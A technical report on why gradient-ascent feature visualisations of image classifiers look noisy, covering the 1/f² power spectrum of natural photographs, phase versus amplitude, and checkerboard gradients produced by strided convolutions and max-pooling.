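# High-frequency bias in gradient-based visualisations and the power spectrum of natural images

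## Making images by gradient ascent and describing them by frequency

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. It synthesises an image rather than searching through photographs. A program starts from random pixels and gradually changes them to make the chosen part of the network more active. Ideally the finished image shows a recognisable pattern, such as fur, a wheel or a dog's face, but without further constraints it usually shows fine-grained noise. Photographs contain little energy at such fine scales (the amplitude of their detail falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency), and many of the remedies use that fact. Understanding the problem and the remedies requires some knowledge of gradient ascent on pixels and the Fourier transform.

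### Gradient ascent on an image

Most networks in this literature are convolutional networks that classify photographs. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous layer. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of how strongly the filter responds at every position, and one position in one channel is a neuron. The last layer gives one score per class, called the class logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In this report, a "unit" is whatever part of the network a researcher wants to visualise, which can be a neuron, a channel, a class logit, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons). Its activation is a single number a(x) that depends on the image x.

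Training adjusts the weights of the network and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation does the reverse. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can carry on past the first layer down to the pixels. There it yields the input gradient g, the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, g has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, so it is itself an image of the same size. The procedure is then short:

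1. Choose a unit and fill an image x with random values.
2. Run the network forward to get a(x), and backward to get g.
3. Replace x by x + ηg, where the step size η is a small number that the researcher picks by trial.
4. Repeat until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the update x ← x + ηg in essentially this form in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and explain why synthetic images are useful even though photographs are plentiful. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph whether the bird or the branch matters. A synthetic image contains only what the optimisation added and what remains of the starting noise.

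The choice of objective changes the resulting image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual objectives: a neuron at one position, a whole channel over all positions, a class logit, and a class probability after softmax. Most of its images use the channel objective. For classes, the logit works better than the probability. The standard explanation is that the probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k, so an image can raise it by lowering the scores of the other classes, without containing anything that looks like c. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried both and kept the logit for this reason. Olah and colleagues leave open the possibility that softmax is merely hard to optimise through. More recent work has added other targets; *SALVE* (2025), for instance, maximises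 a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

### What the plain procedure produces

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, calling it activation maximisation and applying it to networks with three hidden layers. They looked for the image that maximises a unit's activation among all images of a fixed norm (fixed overall contrast). Each run started from uniform random pixels, and after every gradient step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. One set of networks had learned from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, another from 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For most units, nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, and the pictures showed recognisable fragments of digits,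 gratings and corners. At 20 × 20 pixels, different starts no longer led to the same picture. Erhan and colleagues suspected that larger images were too complicated for a unit to have one simple preferred pattern.

Two papers from 2013 applied gradient ascent to large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximised the class logit minus λ‖x‖², a penalty on the squared size of the image. The resulting pictures showed parts of objects from that class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs instead. They searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found a change that a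 person can hardly see. In their best-known figure, the network labels a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

These altered photographs are called adversarial examples, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the attacks, defences and attempted explanations that followed. Szegedy and colleagues made a comparison on handwritten digits that is relevant to feature visualisation. Changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed for a particular simple classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The exact arrangement of the change across the pixels therefore matters far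 more than its size, although the effective arrangement and a random one can look much the same to a human eye.

A year later, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked how confidently a network could classify an image that shows nothing. They started from the average ImageNet image with slight noise added and followed the gradient of a class probability until that probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Adding regularisation made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

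They also ran a search that used no gradient at all. It began with random pixels, mutated them, and kept whatever scored higher. For 45 of the 1,000 classes it ended with images close to television static that the network assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. The median over all classes was only 21.59%, so gradient-free search finds such images with difficulty. But it does find them, and that makes it hard to dismiss the network's response to static as an accident of how one computes derivatives. (Why the gradient leads there so readily is another matter.)

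Plain gradient ascent typically produces what Olah and colleagues call a "neural network optical illusion". The image is noisy even when the step size is carefully tuned. After a very long run, some of what the neuron genuinely detects tends to appear, but fine patterns still dominate the image. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows the same result for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The final image activates the unit strongly and the network labels it a bell pepper, but a person can't see a pepper in it.

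High-frequency noise remains a problem with newer models. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and optimised the compressed code that it decodes into pictures. In their calibration runs, every channel collapsed into high-frequency noise unless they started from an image that already resembled the feature. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies gradient ascent to a model that predicts activity in the human brain. When the target was the brain's face-selective area, optimising in greyscale avoided the worst of the noise, but optimising in colour, with three times as many numbers to adjust, produced a face overlaid with fine texture.

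A network that classifies photographs well responds more strongly to some images that look like noise than to the images it was trained on. Explaining this puzzle requires a more precise term than "noise".

### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it makes across the image. Low frequencies capture slow changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies capture rapid ones, such as hair, grain and the sharpness of edges. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe the transform of a discrete image as just a change of basis. The same image can be written as a list of pixels or a list of waves, and either can be recovered exactly from the other.

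A row of four pixels is enough to see this. Take the row (6, 2, 6, 2). Its mean is 4, and what remains after subtracting the mean is an alternating pattern of size 2:

(6, 2, 6, 2) = 4 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, 1, −1).

The constant part has frequency zero, and the alternating part makes two full cycles in four pixels. The one frequency between them, a single cycle across the row, is absent from this row. Adding the one-cycle wave (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (7, 3, 5, 1) and leaves the mean and the alternating part unchanged.

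The size of each wave is its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is its power. In the first row, (6, 2, 6, 2), the amplitudes are 4 and 2, so the powers are 16 and 4. The powers add up to 20, which is also the average of the squared pixel values, (36 + 4 + 36 + 4)/4. With suitable scaling, this equality always holds, which is why people speak of the "energy" of an image at a given frequency. Shifting the row by one pixel gives (2, 6, 2, 6). The amplitudes stay the same, but the light and dark pixels swap places. This is a change in phase, the position of a wave's peaks.

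For an image of N × N pixels the waves run in every orientation. As MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* sets out, the wave with k_x cycles across and k_y cycles down has, at column m and row n, the value

exp(2πi (k_x m + k_y n)/N),

whose real part is a cosine with straight stripes. The transform assigns to each pair (k_x, k_y) a complex number F(k_x, k_y). Course notes from the University of Auckland give the standard vocabulary: the magnitudes |F| form the amplitude spectrum, the angles form the phase spectrum, and |F|² is the power spectrum.

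One cycle of a wave needs at least two pixels, a light one and a dark one, so a row of N pixels holds at most N/2 cycles. The limit is 112 cycles per image for the common input size of 224 pixels. It was 6 for the patches that Erhan and colleagues used, so they could hold far less fine noise than the inputs of later networks. Those patches were also whitened, meaning that earlier processing had evened out the energy across frequencies, so coarse structure no longer dominated the training data as it usually does.

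A full two-dimensional spectrum has as many coefficients as the image has pixels, so researchers usually condense it into a curve. They group the coefficients by distance from zero frequency, f = √(k_x² + k_y²), and average over each ring, which discards orientation and keeps only coarseness. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, average amplitudes in this way over 1,000 images, then fit a straight line to the curve. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail there is. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use ring-averaged power S(f) and summarise it as the "expected frequency", the integral of f·S(f), which grows as more power is at high frequencies.

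Ring averages can mislead because the outer rings contain many more coefficients than the inner ones. On a 224-pixel grid, about 80% of all coefficients lie above 56 cycles. Independent random pixels have the same expected power at every frequency, so their ring average is flat, but about 80% of their energy lies above 56 cycles, which is why they look fine-grained.

With these measures, one can check the complaint that visualisations are noisy. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet class logits of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and compared their average spectrum with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The synthetic images had much more energy at high frequencies, even though they were made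 with a Fourier parameterisation, which optimises weighted waves instead of pixels and already boosts low frequencies. Fel and colleagues did not see the excess in older networks such as VGG, so its size evidently depends on the network as well as on the procedure.

### The spectrum of the gradient

The energy in a finished visualisation has only two possible origins: the starting image and the steps. Because the Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, T steps of plain gradient ascent give

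F(x_T) = F(x_0) + η [F(g_0) + F(g_1) + … + F(g_{T−1})].

A frequency that is absent from the starting image and from every gradient therefore cannot appear in the result. For a linear unit, gradient ascent from a blank image produces a scaled copy of the gradient, with the same proportions of coarse and fine components. Suppose the unit multiplies a four-pixel row by the weights (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) and adds up the products. Its input gradient is that list of weights, whatever the image, with a mean of 0.5 and an alternating part of 1. A hundred steps of size 0.1 from a blank row produce (15, −5, 15, −5), with a mean of 5 and an alternating part of 10.

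In a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, so the spectrum of the visualisation also depends on how the phase of each wave changes. A wave with the same phase in every gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps, while one whose phase varies randomly grows only with the square root of that number. The spectrum of one gradient is therefore only an approximate guide to the spectrum of the visualisation.

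A saliency map uses the same gradient to mark the pixels in a particular photograph to which the network's output is most sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues, who presented the method alongside their synthetic class images, approximate the class score near a photograph x₀ by a linear function, S(x) ≈ wᵀx + b, where w is the input gradient at x₀. At each pixel, they then display the largest absolute value of w across the three colour channels. This takes one backward pass and leaves the photograph unchanged, while feature visualisation takes many passes and produces a new image.

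Raw saliency maps look grainy too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, substantially reduces their high-frequency artefacts. Muzellec and colleagues compared gradient-based maps with maps from methods that only alter the input and record how the output changes. The gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies, and the excess was already present in the gradient. Measurements on saliency maps are therefore also evidence about feature visualisation, but the signed gradient is safer to analyse than its absolute value, because taking the absolute value can change the balance of frequencies. In the four-pixel example, it turns (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) into (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), so the mean, which is the coarse part, rises from 0.5 to 1 and the alternating, fine part falls from 1 to 0.5.

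The high frequencies have three possible explanations, and more than one could be correct. First, the backward pass may create fine patterns, since layers that skip or pool positions send the gradient back unevenly. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a checkerboard from a single convolution. Second, the network may have learned features that depend on fine detail, in which case the noise is part of what the unit detects. Third, the bias may come from the step itself, because the direction of steepest ascent depends on how distance between images is measured, and ordinary pixel distance treats a coarse wave and a fine wave of equal amplitude as equally large changes.

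## The power spectrum of natural images

A visualisation is only too fine-grained by comparison with something, and the usual comparison is with photographs. Vision scientists measured the spectrum of photographs in the 1980s because they wanted to know what kind of image the eye and brain had evolved to handle. They found a simple law. Averaged over all orientations, the amplitude of the waves in a photograph falls roughly in inverse proportion to their spatial frequency f, so

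amplitude ∝ 1/f and power ∝ 1/f².

A wave with ten cycles across the image has, on average, a tenth of the amplitude and a hundredth of the power of a wave with one cycle. Plotted against frequency on logarithmic axes, amplitude and power follow straight lines with slopes of −1 and −2. Most papers report the exponent α for power, S(f) = A/f^α, where A reflects the overall contrast and α is close to 2.

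Some machine-learning papers mistakenly give the power spectrum the amplitude spectrum's exponent, which is about 1. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, write that natural images have an "approximate 1/f power spectrum", although the two works they cite, by Torralba and Oliva (2003) and by van der Schaaf and van Hateren (1996), found power exponents near 2. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, likewise give the power exponent as α ≈ 1. Between 1 and 100 cycles, power falls by a factor of 10,000 if the exponent is 2, but only by a factor of 100 if it is 1.

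The law describes the average power in each ring, whereas the total power in each ring falls only as 1/f. Comparing two published spectra therefore requires checking whether each shows averages or totals.

### Measurements and their spread

Burton and Moorhead (1987), in *Color and spatial structure in natural scenes*, digitised photographs of terrain and found amplitudes roughly proportional to 1/f. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. He photographed a point of light with the same camera to correct for the blur of the lens and film. All six amplitude spectra had a slope of roughly −1. He presented this as a rough average and named exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky.

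Ruderman and Bialek (1994), in *Statistics of Natural Images*, measured the exponent more precisely. They took 70 photographs in a New Jersey wood in spring, 45 with a lens covering 15 degrees of the visual field and 25 with a longer lens covering 3 degrees. The power spectra of the two sets fell on the same line over about 2.5 decades of frequency (a factor of roughly 300), with an exponent of α = 1.81 ± 0.01.

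That small uncertainty applies to the average over the whole collection, and single photographs vary much more. In *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001) used a database of just over 4,000 calibrated outdoor photographs, with an established average of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 0.43 between images. Their own random sample of 133 gave 1.88 ± 0.42. They found similar averages for computer-generated pictures from the internet, with 1.92 for 30 pictures with detailed modelling and 1.97 for 18 simpler ones. Averages over other collections typically lie between 1.8 and 2.3, according to *Scaling and Power Spectra of Natural Images* (Millane, Alzaidi and Hsiao, 2003).

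Some of the spread comes from the subject matter. Sky has a very different spectrum from trees, and Torralba and Oliva found that the spectra of face photographs fall off more steeply than those of natural scenes. Power also varies with orientation. Reinhard and colleagues found most power near the horizontal and vertical directions, which researchers attribute partly to horizons and tree trunks. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, examined a large set of photographs and concluded that both the total power and its dependence on frequency vary considerably between images and between orientations within an image. The differences in total power, which correspond to contrast, were the more informative of the two.

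The law is least certain at the highest frequencies, where the noise in visualisations also appears. Reinhard and colleagues computed frequencies up to 256 cycles per image but fitted their line only to the lowest 127, because aliasing, camera noise and lens blur can distort higher frequencies. This is less of a problem for neural networks because a 224-pixel input is usually a shrunken photograph. Its finest detail was medium-scale detail in the original file, where the measurements are better.

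### Energy per octave

An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 7 to 14 cycles. A ring of radius f and width 1 contains about 2πf coefficients. If each has power 1/f², the ring's energy is about 2πf × 1/f² = 2π/f, and integrating this from f to 2f gives 2π ln 2. The result doesn't depend on f, so every octave holds the same energy. This is because the number of coefficients per octave grows at the same rate as the power of each falls. Field checked this on his six photographs and found that no octave consistently held more energy than the others.

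A 224-pixel image spans about 6.8 octaves, from 1 to 112 cycles per image, so each octave holds about 15% of a natural image's energy. In an image of random pixels, which has a flat spectrum, the top octave holds three quarters of the energy.

| Cycles per image | Power ∝ 1/f² (photographs) | Power ∝ 1/f (the mistaken law) | Flat (random pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 41% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 7–14 | 15% | 6% | 1% |
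| 14–28 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| 28–56 | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| 56–112 | 15% | 50% | 75% |

These shares leave out the corners of the square frequency grid, where frequencies reach 158 cycles. Including the corners raises the share above 56 cycles to about 17% for photographs and to the 80% mentioned earlier for random pixels.

The confusion over exponents also looks more serious in light of the table. If power fell as 1/f, half of a photograph's energy would be in the top octave, and a rather grainy visualisation would pass as natural. The mistake has little effect for Kitessa and Zhao because they divide the spectrum into bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, which suits a 1/f² law well.

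The share of power in the top octave depends strongly on the exponent. It is about 21% for Ruderman and Bialek's exponent of 1.81. In Reinhard and colleagues' sample, it is about a third for a photograph whose spectrum is one standard deviation shallower than average (α = 1.46) and about 7% for one that is one standard deviation steeper (α = 2.30). Ordinary photographs therefore differ several-fold in how much fine detail they contain, and a visualisation with the average spectrum is typical only of the collection as a whole. Even the shallower photograph has a much smaller share than random pixels, which have 75%.

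### Why the power falls as 1/f²

Field's explanation starts from viewing distance. Suppose a photographer doubles her distance from a hillside. Every pattern on it shrinks to half its size in the picture, so the energy that was between 4 and 8 cycles is now between 8 and 16. If photographs have the same statistics whatever the distance, the energy in a band from f to nf must be some constant K for every f:

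∫ g(f) 2πf df = K, with the integral running from f to nf,

where g(f) is the average power of one coefficient. Only g(f) = k/f² satisfies this. The property is called scale invariance, and Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, considers it perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

Ruderman and Bialek tested scale invariance without using the Fourier transform. They averaged the contrast of their woodland photographs over boxes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side and plotted how often each value occurred. After they divided the values by the standard deviation at each box size, the six curves lay on top of one another. This is a looser kind of scale invariance than Field's, since it lets the total contrast change with scale, and it is compatible with exponents other than 2. At α = 1.81, each octave holds about 14% more energy than the one below it. They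 also stress that the invariance is a property of the collection, so a particular photograph need not look the same at every magnification.

Scale invariance only partly explains the power spectrum, because it needs an explanation itself. Ruderman and Bialek point out that scenes contain objects at all distances, so no particular size in the picture should stand out. The objects themselves must also come in many sizes, since satellite images of the earth's surface, which show everything from nearly the same distance, gave results similar to Field's (van Hateren, 1993).

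Most accounts add a second factor, sharp edges. A row of pixels that switches abruptly between dark and light is a sum of sine waves with 1, 3, 5, 7, ... cycles, whose amplitudes are proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, .... The amplitudes for a single edge therefore fall as 1/f. In a two-dimensional image, however, the waves that make up a straight edge all run in one direction, so only a fixed number of the 2πf coefficients in each ring contain the edge's 1/f² power. The ring average therefore falls faster, as 1/f³.

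Edges alone therefore give too steep a slope, and a mixture of object sizes corrects it. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz, 2001) treats a scene as a collage of regions of constant brightness. The ring-averaged spectrum of a single region is flat at frequencies too low to resolve the region, and its envelope falls as 1/f³ at frequencies high enough to resolve the region's outline. At any frequency, the slope for the whole image is a weighted mean of the slopes for its regions, so it lies between 0 and −3.

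A short calculation shows how this can come to −2. Let s be the size of an object as a fraction of the image width. Its power is about s⁴ at frequencies below 1/s and about s/f³ above. Suppose that the number of objects of size s is proportional to 1/s³, so that each doubling of size covers the same total area. Adding up the objects' contributions at frequency f gives

∫ s⁻³ · s⁴ ds (over s < 1/f) + ∫ s⁻³ · (s/f³) ds (over s > 1/f) = 1/(2f²) + 1/f² = 3/(2f²).

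A third of the power comes from small objects with a slope of 0 and two thirds from larger ones with a slope of −3, so the average slope is −2. This calculation treats the objects as transparent and adds them together. In the more realistic dead leaves model, nearer objects hide farther ones. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) uses this model with the same 1/s³ distribution to produce approximately scale-invariant images.

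Researchers have disagreed about which ingredient matters more. Balboa and colleagues argue that edges are consistent with the law under a wide variety of size distributions. Millane and colleagues tried to settle the matter by simulation. They filled 512-pixel images with 1,000 discs of 10 to 50 pixels in radius and varied one property at a time:

- Opaque discs with sharp edges gave an exponent of about 2.8, whatever the distribution of sizes within that range.
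- Transparent discs gave almost the same exponent, but the spectrum was straight over a smaller range of frequencies.
- Discs with blurred rims gave exponents between 4.0 and 4.6 and no convincing straight line.
- Discs whose sizes followed an exponential distribution instead of a power law gave a similar exponent to the opaque discs, again over a somewhat smaller range.

Millane and colleagues concluded that edges are necessary and that a power law of sizes merely extends the range. Their result for blurred rims supports the first conclusion well. The second is weaker because it seems to result from the range of frequencies they fitted. They fitted their lines from a tenth to seven tenths of the highest frequency, or about 26 to 179 cycles if the highest is 256, the most such an image can hold. The smallest discs in the main simulations were 20 pixels across, which corresponds to about 26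 cycles. Nearly all the fitted frequencies therefore represent detail finer than the discs, where theory predicts an exponent of 3 for any mixture of sizes. They attribute the higher exponent than in natural images to the choice of discs. The absence of smaller objects seems a likelier reason, since real scenes contain leaves, gravel and grain down to the size of a pixel.

### The spectrum as a covariance matrix

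Besides describing average energy, the spectrum summarises how pixels vary together. The covariance of two pixels is positive if they tend to be bright together, and zero if knowing one does not improve a linear prediction of the other. For a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, a table of all the covariances has 50,176 rows and columns, or about 2.5 billion entries.

The table becomes far simpler if the statistics are stationary, meaning that they do not depend on position. Two pixels five columns apart then have the same covariance wherever they are, and C(d) can stand for the covariance at separation d. For a row of N pixels with the mean removed and with its ends joined into a loop, the average product of two Fourier coefficients is

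E[F(k) · conj F(l)] = Σ_d C(d) exp(−2πikd/N) × Σ_n exp(−2πi(k − l)n/N),

where conj denotes the complex conjugate. The second sum equals N if k = l and zero otherwise. Different frequencies are therefore uncorrelated, and the only non-zero entries of the covariance matrix, rewritten in terms of waves, are those on its diagonal. Up to the factor N, they are the Fourier transform of C(d), which is the power spectrum. Reinhard and colleagues cite this relation as the Wiener–Khintchine theorem.

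Intuitively, shifting an image sideways changes the phase of each coefficient by an angle proportional to its frequency. If every shift is equally likely, the relative phase of two different waves takes all values equally often, so the product of their coefficients averages to zero.

Suppose four pixels in a loop each have variance 5, covariance 2 with each of their two neighbours and covariance 1 with the pixel opposite. The variance is then 5 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 10 along the constant pattern, 5 − 1 = 4 along either of the one-cycle waves, and 5 − 2 + 1 − 2 = 2 along the alternating pattern. Coarse waves have more variance than fine ones because neighbouring pixels are similar. Photographs have a steep spectrum for the same reason, since nearby pixels usually belong to the same object. Burton and Moorhead's model of their terrain scenes represents this similarity by predicting each pixel as a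 fixed fraction of its neighbour plus fresh noise, so the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step.

In real photographs the coefficients are only nearly uncorrelated, because the left edge does not continue into the right one and sky is more common at the top than at the bottom. To reduce the mismatch between edges, Reinhard and colleagues faded each image out towards its borders before transforming it. With these reservations, the 1/f² law reduces the 2.5 billion covariances to two numbers, A and α. It also provides a measure of how unusual a change to an image is. By this measure, a fine wave is a much more unusual departure from the average photograph than a coarse wave of the same amplitude.

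### What the spectrum leaves out

The power spectrum discards phase. If a program keeps the amplitudes of a photograph and replaces its phases with random ones, the new image has the same power spectrum but looks like cloudy texture with no objects in it. The objects disappear because edges depend on phase. The waves in the edge described above have amplitudes 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, but they form an edge only because they all rise through zero at the same place. With random phases, they add up to an irregular ripple.

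Covariances depend only on the power spectrum, so they cannot distinguish images that have the same spectrum but different phases. Van der Schaaf notes that statistics of pairs of pixels do not describe edges. Ruderman and Bialek's woodland photographs show some of this missing structure, since their contrast values did not follow the bell curve that a sum of many independent waves would produce, even after averaging over boxes of about 1,000 pixels. Thomson and Foster (1997) report in *Role of second- and third-order statistics in the discriminability of natural images* that several studies had concluded that most of the structural information in an image is in its phase spectrum.

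The best-known demonstration is by Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*. They exchanged the amplitudes of two photographs but left the phases unchanged. Each resulting image clearly resembled the photograph that had supplied its phases. Crystallographers had seen the same effect with molecules. When they combined the phases of one structure with the amplitudes of a different one, most of the atoms appeared at their positions in the structure that had supplied the phases.

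Oppenheim and Lim also tried each part on its own. With the amplitudes of a photograph and all phases set to zero, nothing recognisable remained. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had earlier described such an image as a small bright region on a dark background. With the original phases and all amplitudes set to one, the scene was recognisable but looked noisy and stripped of its coarse structure. The 1/f law explains that appearance, because making the amplitudes equal boosts a typical wave in proportion to its frequency f, and so boosts the finest detail most. Oppenheim and Lim also combined the original phases with amplitudes averaged over many other images, and the result still kept many features of the original. MACO, one of the remedies for noisy visualisations, similarly fixes the amplitudes at the natural average and optimises only the phases.

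Phase matters so much because it records where things are, as in the shifted row of four pixels. A filter that changes only amplitudes can blur or sharpen a line but leaves it in place. The swap also works partly because photographs have similar amplitude spectra, so each one receives amplitudes close to its own. Amplitudes can still matter. Oppenheim and colleagues warned in 1979 that equalising the amplitudes of a particular image could in some cases damage or obliterate important features.

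Amplitudes also affect how well people see what the phases encode. Reinhard and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked at sequences of pictures that gradually changed from a car into a bull. The experimenters altered the slope of the spectrum and measured the smallest step between pictures that participants could notice. Participants could detect the smallest steps when α was close to 2, and they did worse when the spectrum was steeper or shallower.

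## High frequencies created by the backward pass

A typical convolutional classifier halves an image's resolution five times, so a 224-pixel-wide image ends up as maps 7 positions wide. Some layers do this with a strided convolution, whose filter moves two pixels at a time instead of one. Others use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with a single value. Backpropagation runs through the same layers in reverse, so each of them divides the gradient at one position among several. Uneven division adds fine detail that the coarser gradient did not contain. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call this an important cause of the noise, but add that they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

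### Strided convolutions

Consider a row of pixels and a filter with three weights of 1 that moves two pixels at a time. Its outputs are x₁ + x₂ + x₃, then x₃ + x₄ + x₅, and so on. Pixel 3 contributes to two outputs and pixel 4 to only one. If the unit adds up all the outputs, the input gradient from pixel 3 onwards is

(2, 1, 2, 1, …) = 1.5 × (1, 1, 1, 1, …) + 0.5 × (1, −1, 1, −1, …).

The alternating part has the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, and it accounts for 10% of the energy (0.25 out of 2.5). In two dimensions, the row and column patterns multiply, so the gradients are 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the alternating parts together account for 19% of the energy.

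*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) attributes the checkerboards in many computer-generated images to uneven overlap between neighbouring copies of a filter. The overlap is uneven whenever the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride. Image generators often enlarge a coarse map with the same operation that backpropagation applies to a convolution, so gradients can contain checkerboards too.

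The backward pass through a stride of 2 puts a zero between neighbouring gradient values and then applies the filter. In the Fourier transform of a 224-pixel row, the zeros turn a wave of k cycles into two equally strong waves, one with k cycles and a copy with 112 − k. A filter with three equal weights multiplies the constant part (k = 0) by 3 and its copy at 112 cycles by 1, which explains the ratio of 1.5 to 0.5 above. A filter with two equal weights multiplies them by 2 and 0, so the copy disappears.

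Two of the three-weight layers in succession give the gradient (3, 2, 3, 1), repeated along the row. This gradient contains an alternating part of size 0.75 and a slower wave, (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), with half the frequency. A network that halves its resolution five times can therefore leave patterns with 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles across the image. Odena and colleagues report that stacked layers often compound each other's patterns, although the layers could in principle cancel them.

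A filter as wide as its stride covers each pixel once, but the weights can still differ between pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) applies a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16 × 16 image, with a stride of 2. The blocks do not overlap, so each pixel's gradient is the one weight that multiplies it. Every 2 × 2 block of the gradient therefore contains three 1s and a −1. Its mean is 0.5 and its average squared value is 1, so the constant part has a quarter of the energy and the finest waves have the rest. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would receive all four weights, which add up to 2, and there would be no pattern. The stride sets how often the pattern repeats, and its strength depends on the weights, which a real network learns.

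### Max-pooling

Max-pooling passes on the largest value in each block, usually 2 × 2. A tiny change to the other three values doesn't affect the output, so the largest value receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. If the incoming gradient is 1, the sum of squares in the block is 1. Dividing the gradient evenly would give each position 1/4, for a sum of squares of 1/4. Three quarters of the energy is therefore variation inside the block, whichever position holds the maximum.

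Average-pooling divides the gradient evenly within each block, so the gradient varies only between blocks. The resulting steps are small and matter little for coarse waves. For a 7-cycle wave along a row of 224 pixels, the steps put only about 1% of the energy into a high-frequency copy at 105 cycles.

Max-pooling produces a less regular pattern than a stride because the position of the maximum depends on the image. Odena and colleagues saw disorganised high-frequency noise alongside the usual checkerboards and believe max-pooling caused it.

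### From the gradient to the image

The pattern that a stride creates in the gradient is fixed to the pixel grid, so it keeps the same phase and builds up over many steps of gradient ascent. With max-pooling, a positive gradient raises the largest value in the block, which makes that value more likely to be the largest again at the next step.

Odena and colleagues observed this build-up in DeepDream, a form of gradient ascent that exaggerates whatever a layer responds to. The artefacts were severe when the network stayed in one position relative to the image, and milder when it moved at every step. Moving helps because a one-pixel shift turns (2, 1, 2, 1) into (1, 2, 1, 2), and the two average to 1.5 everywhere.

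Experiments with generative adversarial networks provided further evidence. In these networks, a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A discriminator with a stride of 2 in its first layer led to strong patterns that repeated every two pixels in the generated images, whereas an ordinary convolution in that layer led to very mild ones.

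Backpropagation computes the derivative correctly, so these patterns are not errors in the gradient. The unit in the three-weight example is twice as sensitive to every second pixel. With max-pooling, the derivative is also correct but holds only for very small changes. In a block with the values 5, 4.9, 1 and 1, the second value has a gradient of zero, yet raising it by 0.2 would make it the maximum and change the output. The patterns describe the network accurately, but they reflect how its layers sample the image more than what it recognises, so whether they count as artefacts depends on what the viewer wants to know.

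### Measurements in full-sized networks

Muzellec and colleagues looked for the effect in ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. At each layer, from the output back to the pixels, they computed the slope of the gradient's ring-averaged amplitude spectrum, which they call the "power/frequency slope". A slope closer to zero means the gradient contains more fine detail. The slope was stable within each block of layers and jumped towards zero at each max-pooling layer between blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar curve. A version that downsampled with average-pooling had clearly steeper slopes, so its gradient contained less fine detail.

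The jumps are weaker evidence than they seem. The gradient map doubles in width at each one, so its spectrum covers twice the frequency range, and the same total fall gives half the slope. Muzellec and colleagues advise against comparing slopes between blocks for this reason. The evidence implicating downsampling comes from comparing different networks at the same layer, which avoids the problem.

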